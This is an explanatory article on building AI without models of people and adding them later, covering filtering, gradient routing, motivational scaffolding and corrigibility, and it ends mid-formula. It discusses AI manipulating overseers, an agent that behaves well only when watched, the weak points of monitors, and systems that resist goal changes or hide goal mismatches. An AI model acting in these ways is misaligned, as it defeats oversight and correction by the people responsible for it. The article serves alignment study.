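# Adding human models to AI after a phase without them

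## Why human models might be postponed, and what the transition is

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. Most of its methods teach systems about people, including what they approve of, how they choose and what they say they care about. A few researchers have proposed that developers first build powerful AI that knows physics, chemistry and engineering but has almost no information about people, and teach AI systems human values only later. Developers could then teach the existing systems or build new ones alongside them. Either way, they would be giving a powerful technology information that its builders had left out for safety.

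### The terms

A human model is any part of an AI system that represents how people think, behave and judge, or what they want. The term comes from Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Kumar worked at the AI company DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They meant the term broadly, to cover both models of human approval and attempts to imitate human thinking for other purposes.

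A home heating system illustrates the other terms. A thermostat that estimates when the residents will come home has a very small human model. If it also uses their adjustments of the dial to infer which temperature they like, it is doing value learning, which means inferring what people want from their behaviour, statements or judgements so that a system can act on it. The boiler controller only reads pressures and temperatures and adjusts the flame. It is a simple analogue of a restricted system, a capable AI system that works in technical domains without human models. If the owner later decides that the heating should fit the residents' habits and wishes, the house goes through a transition, the step at which human models and value learning are added after a phase without them.

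The proposals concern systems far more capable than a boiler controller, ones that might design new materials or scan a brain in detail. The restricted phase is the period in which the most capable AI systems in use would all be restricted systems. Even then, "without human models" is a matter of degree, because, as Kumar and Garrabrant pointed out, an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever set it. When a system picks up such information although nobody gave it data about people, that information is called an implicit human model.

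### The case for waiting

Kumar and Garrabrant start by distinguishing what people want, on reflection, from the procedures they use to judge whether they have got it, such as giving approval or looking quickly at a plan when short of time. These procedures are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people want, and a human model captures the proxies. When a system optimises hard for a proxy, the proxy tends to become a worse measure of what it stood for, an effect economists call Goodhart's law.

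Human models make human checks on an AI system less independent. Suppose a system proposes a design, such as the city transit network Kumar and Garrabrant imagine, and engineers review it before anyone builds it. If the system has information about transport and none about the engineers, a design that looks good to them is fair evidence of a good design. If it also has a detailed model of how the engineers judge, its search may have settled on whatever persuades them. The probability that a design is good given that it looks good to the reviewers, P(good | looks good), falls as more of the system's information concerns how designs look to them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a pupil who studies old exam papers instead of the material. The higher the mark climbs, the less it reveals about what the pupil knows. Leaving out human models only partly solves the problem, because engineers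 who repeatedly reject a bad design, repair the system and try again will select for designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection is weaker than that of a search inside the system.

Human models also make manipulation easier. To hide its activity, find holes in its overseers' security or persuade them, a system needs to predict their mistakes, and a good psychological model helps it do that. Kumar and Garrabrant described modelling people and manipulating them as close together in the space of possible designs. In a public conversation in February 2021 with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant explained that by "close" he meant hard for overseers to tell apart. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of work, overseers might learn to distinguish a system that reasons about physics from one that reasons about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing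 a system that models people in order to serve them from one that models them in order to manipulate them. If he is right, overseers could rely on the first, easier distinction during a restricted phase, but would need the second after the transition.

Bugs are another reason to postpone human models. A system's behaviour depends on its knowledge, and an implementation error changes that dependence in ways nobody intended. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the very worst outcomes require information about people, for example if a programmer gets the sign wrong in an objective based on human values. They add that a system that accurately encodes human values and cares about them gives outsiders something to threaten. They also have two lesser concerns: a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts goal-directed creatures might develop goal-directed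 parts of its own, though they think human models raise this second risk only a little.

No experiment supports these arguments, and Kumar and Garrabrant did not present them as decisive. They concluded that developers must model humans very well if doing so is a good idea, and otherwise had best not do it at all. The choice is therefore a "configuration bit", a switch that a project should probably set when it first conceives its approach. A project that plans a transition sets the switch to "off" and flips it later. The argument does not rule this out, but it suggests a difficulty, since designers who settle on "off" have every reason to build for "off" throughout. Kumar and Garrabrant did not explain how to flip the switch. Among other things, they asked for research that makes systems without human models safer without teaching them about people at all.

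Yet the essay also explains why leaving human models out permanently may be a poor choice. Kumar and Garrabrant could not see how to get to a good future from a system that proves any theorem or manufactures things atom by atom. Giving people a superintelligent system that does not encode their values in some way would not obviously lead to a world in which those values count, and a second step would have to fill that gap.

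### Plans that already have a second step

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, described a two-stage plan in entries for Arbital, an online encyclopedia with a large section on alignment. The first stage is a task-directed AGI. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines the task-directed kind as one that follows people's orders, each of which can be completed with a bounded amount of effort. Its opposite is a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals in the world autonomously. Yudkowsky preferred the task-directed kind because it can ask its users about ambiguous orders, its builders can limit its power to what the job requires, and it is probably simpler to specify "cure cancer" without killing patients than to specify everything people value. He described the gain as a step down from "impossibly difficult"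 to "insanely difficult". One drawback is that the people who give the orders hold unusual power for as long as the system runs and may be tempted to misuse it.

One subtype, the behaviorist genie, comes close to a restricted system. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines it as an AI whose designers keep it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved list of models allows. It might understand matter well enough to invent nanotechnology but have little grasp of its programmers, other AI systems or itself. Yudkowsky sketched two ways to build one. In the first, the system can modify itself, but it detects when a problem might turn into one about minds and routes it to the approved models. In the second, the system does not improve itself, and its engineers, who know its algorithm, have shaped its abilities so that it is bad at modelling people. The ban could have an exception that lets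 the system model some of its programmers' intentions in more detail, but not in enough detail to manipulate them.

Yudkowsky did not claim that ignorance of minds makes a system safe. Most of the other problems remain, including corrigibility, a system's disposition to let its operators correct it, change its goals or shut it down. He also named a drawback that affects the transition. An AI that cannot study minds cannot help in the obvious ways with working out what people value, so its developers would finish the restricted phase with excellent engineering tools but little machine help for the problem they had left until last. A commenter beneath the entry doubted that the restriction makes the problem much easier, and found it hard to imagine an AI that stays under control until it starts thinking about people. In the commenter's view, such a failure would point to a deep flaw that was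 there from the start and would have come out one way or another, so the transition would only expose it.

Yudkowsky's target for the second stage, coherent extrapolated volition, was much more ambitious. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defines it as roughly what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly, to whatever extent most of them would then want the same things. In the entry's example, a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade, so you bring that because you think your friend would want it if they knew what was there. To do this, you use a model of your friend's mind and correct it for a missing fact. Doing the same for all of humanity is the most demanding form of value learning, and no system without human models could attempt it.

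Extrapolated volition is the best-known target for a second AI. Yudkowsky, who invented it, proposed that a project build a task-directed AGI first. The mission is open-ended, and phrases in its description such as "know more" are themselves loaded with values. He expected that developers would need to build a system that learns goals, then add a layer that learns to do what they mean, and then add extrapolated volition on top. He thought it improbable that anyone would get all this right in a first smarter-than-human machine. The target can also serve as a promise, because people can agree in advance on what their successors should do with a later AI while nobody yet knows what the answer will be or whom it will favour. The transition is then partly political, since somebody has to keep the promise. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky added that extrapolated volition probably wasn't a good thing for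 unenhanced humans to attempt anyway, even with a long time to deliberate.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, described a similar first stage in 2020 under the name STEM AI (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems from these fields and use transparency tools, which examine what goes on inside a model, to check that it considers nothing beyond its sandbox. Hubinger warned that a model that stays inside the sandbox could still create other models that do not. If the sandbox holds, the economic return could be enormous, from cures for major diseases to nanotechnology. The model could also give its owners a large enough lead over everyone else to invest heavily in aligning other, more general AI, a second step that Hubinger mentioned only briefly.

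A phase without human models can leave the world less prepared for the transition than it was before. Hubinger argued that STEM AI cannot do alignment research, because its safety depends on not thinking about people, and aligning an AI with people requires thinking about them. Its inventions could also make advanced AI easier to build without making it more likely to be aligned. Developers might steer it towards technology that helps with alignment, such as whole brain emulation, but Hubinger thought it quite unclear how far that was possible or would help.

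*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a limited AI called "Scientist AI", which would build theories about the world and give probabilities for answers to questions. It is meant to have no persistent goals and take no actions beyond its answers, but the design does not restrict its knowledge of people. Making it more active later would therefore be a different step from the transition discussed here, which adds human models.

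### Putting off the problem

In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant said he definitely did not want the restricted phase to last forever, because human values have to get into the future at some point. He granted that the approach is in a sense "punting the problem". Shah did not object to putting the problem off, but he gave a reason why the phase might end by itself. He mostly accepted that a science-only system is the lower risk when it is somewhat smarter than people, but systems far beyond that level frightened him more. A system with goals has a use for resources, so it has a reason to learn about the outside world, including people. It could learn about them quickly and then turn on them.

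Ben Pace, a participant, suggested that someone with very advanced technology could find ways to steer how the world goes. The most direct challenge came from Joe Collman, in the audience, who replied that this seemed to miss the point. One would have to gain that position and then also make the world safe, and the second part looked to him like the tricky one, since being in charge might not bring the AI safety problem any closer to being solved.

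Garrabrant answered with a proof of concept. Alignment researchers have long discussed an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers a question with the help of many copies of that person, each of whom can consult further copies. With present technology, developers could only train an AI to approximate this arrangement, but with enough computing power and a way to scan brains, they could run it directly, which Garrabrant considered much safer. He said he wouldn't want to do this, and another participant, Charlie Steiner, thought the arrangement quite unlikely to preserve human values. The example answers Collman in principle, because it describes a technical advance that would make the second step easier. It doesn't show that a restricted phase would produce that advance, or that the AI's owners would wait for it.

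Developers can take that step in two ways. In an upgrade, they add human models and new goals to an existing restricted system. In the heating example, the owner teaches the boiler controller about the residents. The system being changed is already powerful and may resist the change. In a new build, developers train separate value-learning systems and leave the restricted ones as they are, as if the owner installed a learning thermostat upstairs and left the boiler controller alone. The new systems then have to be trustworthy in a world that already contains powerful ones.

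Either route may be safer than teaching values from the start, or it may leave developers with the original alignment problem and more at stake. Defenders of postponement must show that the restricted phase provides something that makes value learning easier, such as time, better tools or relief from competition. Sceptics need only show that the phase leaves the problem unchanged, because developers would then face it with more powerful machines and less practice at teaching values.

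### The order in which today's systems learned

No restricted phase has happened. Some narrow programs contain little or nothing about people, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and game programs that learn by playing against themselves. The leading general systems, however, learned from human material from the start. Most of today's language models train primarily on huge amounts of internet text, as The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* notes, and people wrote most of that text about human concerns. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* concludes that these systems must therefore grasp very early what people mean by helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. A system can grasp these concepts without being motivated by them.

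Some investors are now funding a different order of development, though for other reasons. David Silver, who worked on DeepMind's Go programs, founded the London start-up Ineffable Intelligence to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Silver's argument is about capability. He thinks that language models are fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge. A system that learns from experience will also learn about people if it encounters them, so Silver's would count as a restricted system only if its developers kept people out of its experience.

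The evidence on the transition is therefore indirect. Researchers can change the goals of a language model that already has a great deal of information about people, or vary when in training they introduce material about values. They can also test whether larger models predict human judgements better than smaller ones. These experiments cover parts of the transition, but they use models that learned human concepts early, so the results may not carry over to a system that learns them only after its other training.

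## Giving an existing system knowledge of people

In the first half of an upgrade, developers give a restricted system information about people. This sounds like ordinary teaching, since the system is capable and the subject is well documented. The result depends on what the system has already learned and on how developers add the new information.

### What the system may already know

Any restricted system would start the transition with some information about people, because tasks reveal something about whoever set them. Kumar and Garrabrant noted in *Thoughts on Human Models* that an abstract puzzle reveals more if its designers tuned it to stand in for a problem people care about, and that a transit network is hard even to specify without describing its passengers. They also cited work by Shah and co-authors (2019) on the information about human preferences that is latent in the world.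 Even with nobody in it, a kitchen with the knives on a high shelf and the plastic cups on a low one is evidence about who lives there and what they worry about.

A system trained on biology questions can learn a little about the people who wrote them, even if nobody gives it data about people. WMDP-Bio is a set of four-option questions that researchers use to gauge knowledge related to biological weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with about 25% for blind guessing. That pattern presumably comes from the question writers' habits rather than from the biology.

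Overseeing a system also gives it information about people. In the 2021 conversation, Shah distinguished feedback on a system's results from feedback on its reasoning. A physics answer can be right or wrong regardless of who checks it, but nobody has a human-independent standard for good reasoning steps. People who grade the steps therefore rely on their own judgement, and the system learns from it. Shah guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the amount of human information a physics system receives by ten, though he admitted he had made the number up. For a system that works in sales or marketing, he thought it would add about 1%, because the work already involves so much information about people.

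Builders who grade how a restricted system reasons teach it about themselves. If they grade only its results, the system has to discover how to reason by something like a long evolutionary search, and Garrabrant conceded that the outcome could be alien and hard to follow. Kumar and Garrabrant also thought an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world was much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people.

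Readers of their essay disagreed about how much knowledge of people must be left out. One commenter held that almost every practical concept is implicitly human, with quantum field theory as the only possible exception. Another replied that the system only has to lack the knowledge that makes particular hazards possible, such as manipulation of its operators. Knowledge of agents in general is a hard case for that standard. A participant in the 2021 conversation pointed out that a system that knows nothing about humans might still attack whoever runs its sandbox, simply because that person is an agent. Garrabrant found reasoning about agents scary, though less so than reasoning about people. Shah said that anyone who takes this path should probably keep out reasoning about agents too.

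A system might also work out what its developers withheld. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) call capabilities entangled when what a network learns for one task also serves another. They argue that a network trained on nothing about biological weapons might still learn enough from general biology to build one. A minor result of theirs shows the mechanism on a tiny scale. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, on five of the ten handwritten digits, and its compressed code also allowed accurate reconstructions of the other five.

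Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, measured a similar spillover in text. They trained small language models on children's stories, leaving out certain themes. They scored a model on a missing theme by finding the point in training at which an ordinary model, trained on everything, predicted such stories equally well. For stories about a deadline or time limit, the ordinary model reached that point 65% of the way through its training.

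Children's stories share most of their vocabulary and plots, so they overlap unusually heavily. Physics probably overlaps much less with psychology. Neither result comes close to showing that a network can deduce human nature from chemistry, but both suggest that developers should measure what a restricted system has already learned before they add anything. Otherwise they cannot tell what the upgrade changed.

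### Teaching a subject late

The simplest way to add human models is to train the system further on data about people. Nobody has done this to a capable system that lacked such data. Researchers have, however, built language models without knowledge of one technical subject and then tried to teach it to them. They did this for security, because a company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers set during training) cannot stop others from training it further, and so wants dangerous knowledge to be hard to restore. These experiments also indicate how much further training it takes to teach a model something that its first training left out.

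O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Before training, they screened every document against a list of terms typical of research on dangerous pathogens. The stricter filter removed any document with two or more of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training set and 9.36% of those in a smaller final set of more specialised text. A looser version filtered the main set in the same way but passed suspicious documents in the final set to a small classifier, which assessed their content and removed only 4.96% of that set. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

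The filtered models scored near chance when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others. Filtering did not lower their scores on general knowledge and common sense. The team then trained them on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of scientific text. They resisted relearning it far better than models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training, a safeguard that earlier researchers had usually undone within several hundred steps. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge. This is mildly good news for a restricted phase, because a system can keep learning other things without necessarily picking up the withheld subject.

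O'Brien and colleagues did not consider 10,000 steps a lot. Their runs took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a few thousand more steps would take little extra compute. They expected good data to be the scarce input, because the makers of the WMDP datasets and tests had spent over $200,000 on them. But text about people is the most plentiful kind, so there will be enough material both for developers who want to carry out an upgrade and for anyone who gets hold of the weights and wants to do it without permission.

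*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) measures relearning in a much smaller model, with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. A model trained without biology articles needed 85 million tokens of biology text to match an ordinary model, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well needed 92 million. The paper's percentages imply that the full training set held roughly 137 million tokens of biology. A model that had learned biology and then gone through a standard unlearning procedure needed only 13 million tokens to relearn it.

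Overcoming real ignorance therefore took about seven times as much training as restoring suppressed knowledge. Developers could use this difference as a rough check before a transition, by teaching an isolated copy of the restricted system a small amount about people and the same amount about another unfamiliar subject. If it learned about people much faster, it probably already had implicit human models.

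Teaching a system about people late may also give poorer results. Shilov and colleagues point to evidence that training on a subject afterwards can be less effective than including it from the start. This matters because Kumar and Garrabrant thought human models should be either very good or absent. A mediocre model of people might be good enough to predict when an engineer will skip a check, but too crude to represent what the engineer is trying to protect.

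### Documents supplied at the time of use

Developers could also leave the weights unchanged and give the system documents about people whenever a task calls for them. O'Brien and colleagues tested the equivalent for biology. They had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers, with instructions to make them hard for a layperson but trivial for one who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract along with the question, even though their ignorance had persisted through thousands of training steps.

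Another safeguard, circuit breaking, did stop models from using the abstracts. It trains a model to scramble its internal processing of chosen topics. But when the team combined further training with the abstracts, none of the defences worked.

O'Brien and colleagues treat this as a weakness of filtering when a company releases its model's weights. They also see a use for it when the company keeps the weights private, since the company could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive documents. An upgrade might work the same way. Operators would add documents about people for one task and remove them afterwards, and the system would retain nothing unless it had written notes somewhere.

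It is unclear how deep such an understanding could go. In the biology test, the answer was in the text, but predicting how a committee will react to a proposal takes more than finding the right sentence. The models that read the abstracts had also learned English from the web, and with it a great deal about people. A restricted system without this background might not understand what a document about loyalty or embarrassment describes. But if it could read ordinary prose with ease, it would already have substantial implicit human models.

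### A component that developers can remove

A third way is to keep knowledge of people in its own part of the network, where developers can switch it on and off. Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing, which does this during training. A neural network learns through many small corrections to its parameters. For each example, an algorithm works backwards from the error to compute how each part of the network contributed to it. In ordinary training, the signal that reaches a unit *v* is the sum of (∂L/∂u)(∂u/∂v) over all the units *u* that it feeds, where L is the error. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a weight α that developers choose for that example. An α of 1 leaves the term unchanged, and an α of 0 blocks the signal along that connection. If developers block the signal from texts about viruses everywhere except in one region, the network stores what it learns from those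 texts in that region, which they can delete after training.

The region tends to learn related material as well as the data routed to it. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed only the word "California" to one chosen position in its internal representation. The words "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" ended up there too. Their proposed explanation, which they call absorption, is that the network also uses the region's features on related unlabelled examples, where those features already reduce the error and so make the network less likely to learn them again elsewhere.

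Absorption would be valuable for human models, because nobody could label every sentence that reveals something about people. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues tried to remove a small model's knowledge of stories about forests and trees while labelling only some of those stories. Routing worked better than filtering, which misses anything unlabelled, but it weakened the model's performance on other stories.

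Shilov and colleagues refined the method by directly blocking corrections to the parameters. In each layer of their Wikipedia model, they confined biology to 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. With those parts set to zero, the model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, the same number as after strict filtering. The procedure made training roughly 5% to 6% less efficient. They also measured leakage in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the removable part. The 144 million Spanish tokens they left unlabelled taught the rest of the network about as much Spanish as 965,000 tokens would in ordinary training, less than 1% as many. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, all tiny by current standards.

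Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. In their design, GRAM, each layer has a large core and a set of small modules, one per subject. The output of a layer is the sum of mᵢEᵢ(h), where h is the input, Eᵢ is the core or one of the modules, and mᵢ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. They trained a model of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a module removed the model's knowledge of that subject about as well as filtering would have, and the model still worked with several modules on at once.

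Their tests of scale address the worry that a large system will infer what its developers withheld. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, those without a subject fell further behind those that had it, so size did not make up for the missing data. This is somewhat reassuring for specialised subjects. But the separation was incomplete by design, because in the 800-million-parameter model the core also learned from about half of the specialist batches. And when the team tried to restore missing subjects, it used only about half a million tokens, a tiny fraction of what O'Brien and colleagues used.

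These methods are an imperfect fit for an upgrade because they delay the use of human models but not the learning of them. The removable module trains alongside the rest of the system, so developers would have to include data about people in the initial training and then keep the module off throughout the restricted phase. The human models would already exist during that phase, and anyone with the weights could switch them on.

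They could avoid this by attaching a module later. Roland and colleagues compared their design with one that does this, adding small components, each trained on one subject, to a finished base model. The two did about equally well on the four technical subjects, which is the closest this research comes to a successful late addition. But each subject had only about 40 million tokens of text, and Roland and colleagues caution that such add-ons may be too small to hold what a model learns in full-scale training. They may therefore be too small for a working knowledge of people, which is surely a bigger subject than Lisp, one of the four tested.

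### From one topic to people in general

These results fall far short of proving that developers can build a system without human models. A word list for dangerous biology removes fewer than one document in ten, but a filter that removed everything informative about people would leave almost nothing to train on, because people wrote nearly all the text on the web. The builders of a restricted system would have to get their data from simulations, equations and measurements, whereas the language models in these experiments trained on text written by people or on machine-generated children's stories.

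O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can show without precise knowledge. This would explain why their own filtering succeeded, while other teams that removed toxic and harmful text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour.

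Some knowledge of people is precise and fairly rare, such as the findings of clinical psychology or the working hours of a particular operator. The rough idea that others have aims and can be mistaken is neither precise nor rare, and a system could learn it from almost any record of creatures competing. Developers might therefore be able to withhold detailed psychology and facts about their own staff, but not the basics. Withholding the details would still help, since deceiving a particular person requires them.

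O'Brien and colleagues also rewrote the dangerous documents with false information and added them to the training data, expecting this to confuse the model. Instead, training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that even false text about biology familiarised the models with the concepts, which helped them exploit shortcuts in the tests. If the same holds for people, developers could not make training data harmless by distorting it, and fiction would also teach a system about people.

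### What overseers give up

Once a system has human models, ordinary mistakes can do more damage. This happened when OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward. It also reversed the sign of a penalty that kept the text natural, so the model still produced fluent prose while training pushed it toward whatever people rated lowest. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. A sign error in a system that models only physics could still be a disaster, but it would not steer the system toward what people most dislike.

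Garrabrant had a different concern, about telling honest thinking about people from manipulative thinking. By 2021 he thought it stronger than anything in the 2019 essay. During a restricted phase, overseers would only need to check whether the system's internal workings carry information about people. He compared this to a test for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Work on fair credit scoring uses a crude test of this kind, in which developers check whether they can predict an applicant's race from the network's last layer. Garrabrant said a test for human models would have to be much better and may depend on a concept nobody has invented yet.

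Such a test is attractive because it need not identify bad intentions. A system has to model people to manipulate them, so overseers can treat any human model as a warning sign. The test therefore flags both honest and manipulative thinking about people, but not thinking about physics.

Before the upgrade, any sign that the system was modelling people could serve as an alarm. Afterwards, modelling people is part of its job, so that alarm would go off constantly. Developers would instead have to tell acceptable uses of the knowledge from unacceptable ones, which is much harder. Suppose the system represents an engineer's worry about a bridge design. It could use this to explain the safety margin more clearly, or to find the phrase that will stop the engineer from asking about it. The facts about the engineer are the same in both cases. The same problem arises if the knowledge of people sits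 in a removable module. Cloud and colleagues suggest that developers could detect the use of a capability by watching for strong activity in the part of the network that holds it. This would be an excellent alarm while the module is supposed to be idle, but after the upgrade the module would be active for both the honest explanation and the manipulative one.

Shah agreed that the second distinction is harder to draw but was much more hopeful that it could be drawn. Overseers can search for situations in which a system misbehaves and train it on them. They can examine the concepts a network has learned for signs of deception, or work out what it would have done in other circumstances. He and Garrabrant did not settle the question, and filtering experiments cannot, because they measure what knowledge a model has, not why it uses that knowledge.

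If Garrabrant is closer to the truth, an upgrade gives up the easier test at a bad time, because a system that learned to reason without human feedback on its process may be the one whose thinking overseers understand least. Someone who accepts his argument therefore has a reason to leave restricted systems restricted and put human models elsewhere.

### The interval before the new goals

Developers have to give a system knowledge of people before they give it new goals, or at the same time. A system without human models cannot represent what its operators want, so it cannot be given a goal such as "do what the operators want". Suppose that developers teach a materials-design system about people on Monday and begin to change its goals on Friday. Between those days, the system is as powerful as before and understands its operators, but it still pursues its old objective, such as a high score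 for the strength of its alloys, because understanding what the operators want would not by itself make it care. It can now predict which reviewer approves designs without rerunning the tests. It can also understand that the operators intend to replace its objective, which might give it a reason to resist.

Mixing the two kinds of training would shorten the interval. Each batch of data could contain both facts about people and examples of the behaviour that developers want. But the system needs some grasp of people before it can understand examples about their wishes, and its goals may not change as fast as its knowledge grows.

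Shah's worry that a very powerful restricted system could learn about people quickly and turn on them is a version of the same problem, except that the system starts the interval itself and nobody has planned for it. The biology experiments give mixed evidence about how fast this might happen. Real ignorance slowed learning by a factor of about seven compared with suppressed knowledge, but the training runs involved take only hours or days, and supplying the right document removed the delay at once. More capable models also tend to need fewer examples. Once a system well beyond human ability has access to a library, its ignorance of people may delay it very little.

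Developers do not have to teach the running system about people. They can copy its weights, cut the copy off from networks and tools, teach it about people, change its goals and test the result while the original keeps running. If the copy turns out badly, they can delete it and start again from the same weights. During the dangerous interval, the copy can do little except produce answers for its testers. This suits a planned upgrade, but it does not cover Shah's case, where the deployed system does the learning, or an upgrade by documents, where a working system receives the knowledge without a training run first.

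The reply also depends heavily on the tests, and Kumar and Garrabrant's point about independent audits applies fully to them. After the first half of the upgrade, the copy has a model of the people who examine it, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence than the same result would have been before the upgrade.

A toy experiment by Cloud and colleagues shows how a system can learn to behave well only under observation. They trained an agent to move around a grid of 25 squares with two targets, a diamond that they wanted it to reach and a ghost that they did not. The agent could see which targets were under oversight. In ordinary training, it lost points for reaching a ghost under oversight and gained points for reaching any other target, including a ghost not under oversight. It learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to head for nearby ghosts that were not. The experiment gave the agent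 the information about oversight. A restricted system would have to work out for itself who was watching, and knowledge of people would enable it to do so.

Gradient routing did better in the same experiment. The researchers routed the two behaviours to separate components and then used only the diamond component, which gave useful results even when only 1% of the targets were under oversight. They describe the setting as simplistic and narrow. The method also requires the rest of the system to behave coherently after developers disable a component.

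Developers could also add human models in small portions and run the same tests on an isolated copy after each one. If behaviour shifted, they would know which portion caused it and could return to the previous version. This would catch a system that changes gradually, but a system that came to understand the tests before it had any reason to act differently might show no change.

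## Replacing an existing system's goals

In the second half of the upgrade, developers have to replace the materials-design system's alloy score with a goal that depends on what people want. By then, the system is already powerful and pursuing a different goal.

### Interim goals

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of replacement motivational scaffolding. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group guide to that part of the book, summarises the method. Developers first give a machine interim values so that it can run, improve and learn about the world. Once its concepts are sophisticated enough to represent the values the developers really want, they replace the interim values with those. The interim values can be very simple, because developers only need to be able to write them in code.

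Replacing a system's goals is hard to time because, as Bostrom pointed out, an unintelligent machine may be unable to represent any value that means something to people, while a superintelligent one may be able to resist the change. The guide suggests that a machine would probably acquire the necessary concepts by interacting with the world, so developers can't avoid the problem by leaving it switched off until it is intelligent enough. As a precaution, Bostrom considered holding the machine at a level that is safe but still lets it represent the intended values, perhaps by limiting its ability to strategize and scheme while letting more innocuous abilities develop.

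A restricted phase follows only half of this advice. It limits the abilities that depend on understanding people, but it also keeps the system from learning the concepts that the final values require, while its engineering ability can grow without limit. By the time the system can represent human values, it may be well past the level of ability at which Bostrom would have replaced its goals. He also expected a mature system to be harder to edit than a young one, because its architecture may have become complex and opaque.

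Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives an old philosophical reason to doubt that a system could learn better final goals for itself, meaning goals it pursues for their own sake. Learning something means adjusting it in response to a measure of error, so a system that learned a new final goal would have to judge the old one against some further standard, and that standard would then be its real final goal. Petersen thinks designers might avoid this problem by blending many simpler goals into a complex one that can be learned. Without something like that, a system that works on alloys can learn that nickel is useful, but it has no standard for judging whether alloys are the wrong goal, so its developers have to change that goal from outside.

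### Why a system might resist

A system will probably achieve more of its goal if it still has that goal tomorrow. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) concluded that almost any final goal therefore gives an agent a reason to prevent changes to its final goals. He considered this more fundamental than a reason to survive. Software can copy itself and move between machines, so the survival of any one copy may not matter to it, but a copy with different goals would be of no use to it.

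Bostrom allowed for exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or because others care what its goals are. It might discard part of a complicated goal if that part isn't likely to be worth the storage it needs. It might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Developers could try to use this last exception by giving the restricted system, from the start, a goal of having whatever goals they send it.

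Without such a provision, telling the system about the developers' intentions does not help. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) considered an agent that maximises one measure of success and learns that its programmers meant it to maximise another. Being corrected would lower its score on its present measure, so the agent has a reason to hide the mismatch. It might even behave as the programmers intended until they can no longer correct it. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) cites growing evidence that language models sometimes act to preserve their existing values when developers try to change them.

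Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible system to do more than tolerate correction. It should not manipulate or deceive its programmers, it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and any new systems it builds should also be correctable. They doubted that developers could achieve this by adding penalties for deception. A penalty gives the system a reason to search for ways of misleading people that fall outside the definition of deception, and a system that runs such a search is dangerous even if the search fails. They say that developers should not fix a toaster design that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

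### Compensating a system for the change

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) instead proposed removing the AI's reason to resist. He imagined an operator ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An intelligent AI would take control of the explosives before it defected. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, taking control of them would only complicate its plan, so it would most likely leave them alone.

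Soares and colleagues worked the idea out for a system with a shutdown button. The system acts once, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. It maximises a utility function U, a rule that gives every outcome a score:

U(a₁, o, a₂) = Uₙ(a₁, o, a₂), if o is not in Press

U(a₁, o, a₂) = Uₛ(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁), if o is in Press

f(a₁) = E[Uₙ | not Press; a₁] − E[Uₛ | Press; a₁]

Here a₁ is the first action, o is what the system then observes, and a₂ is the second action. Press is the set of observations in which someone has pressed the button. Uₙ scores outcomes by the normal goal, and Uₛ scores them by the goal that should take over after a press, which in this case is to shut down. E[…] is the average score the system expects, given its first action and the condition before the semicolon. The compensating term f(a₁) is the difference between the two expectations.

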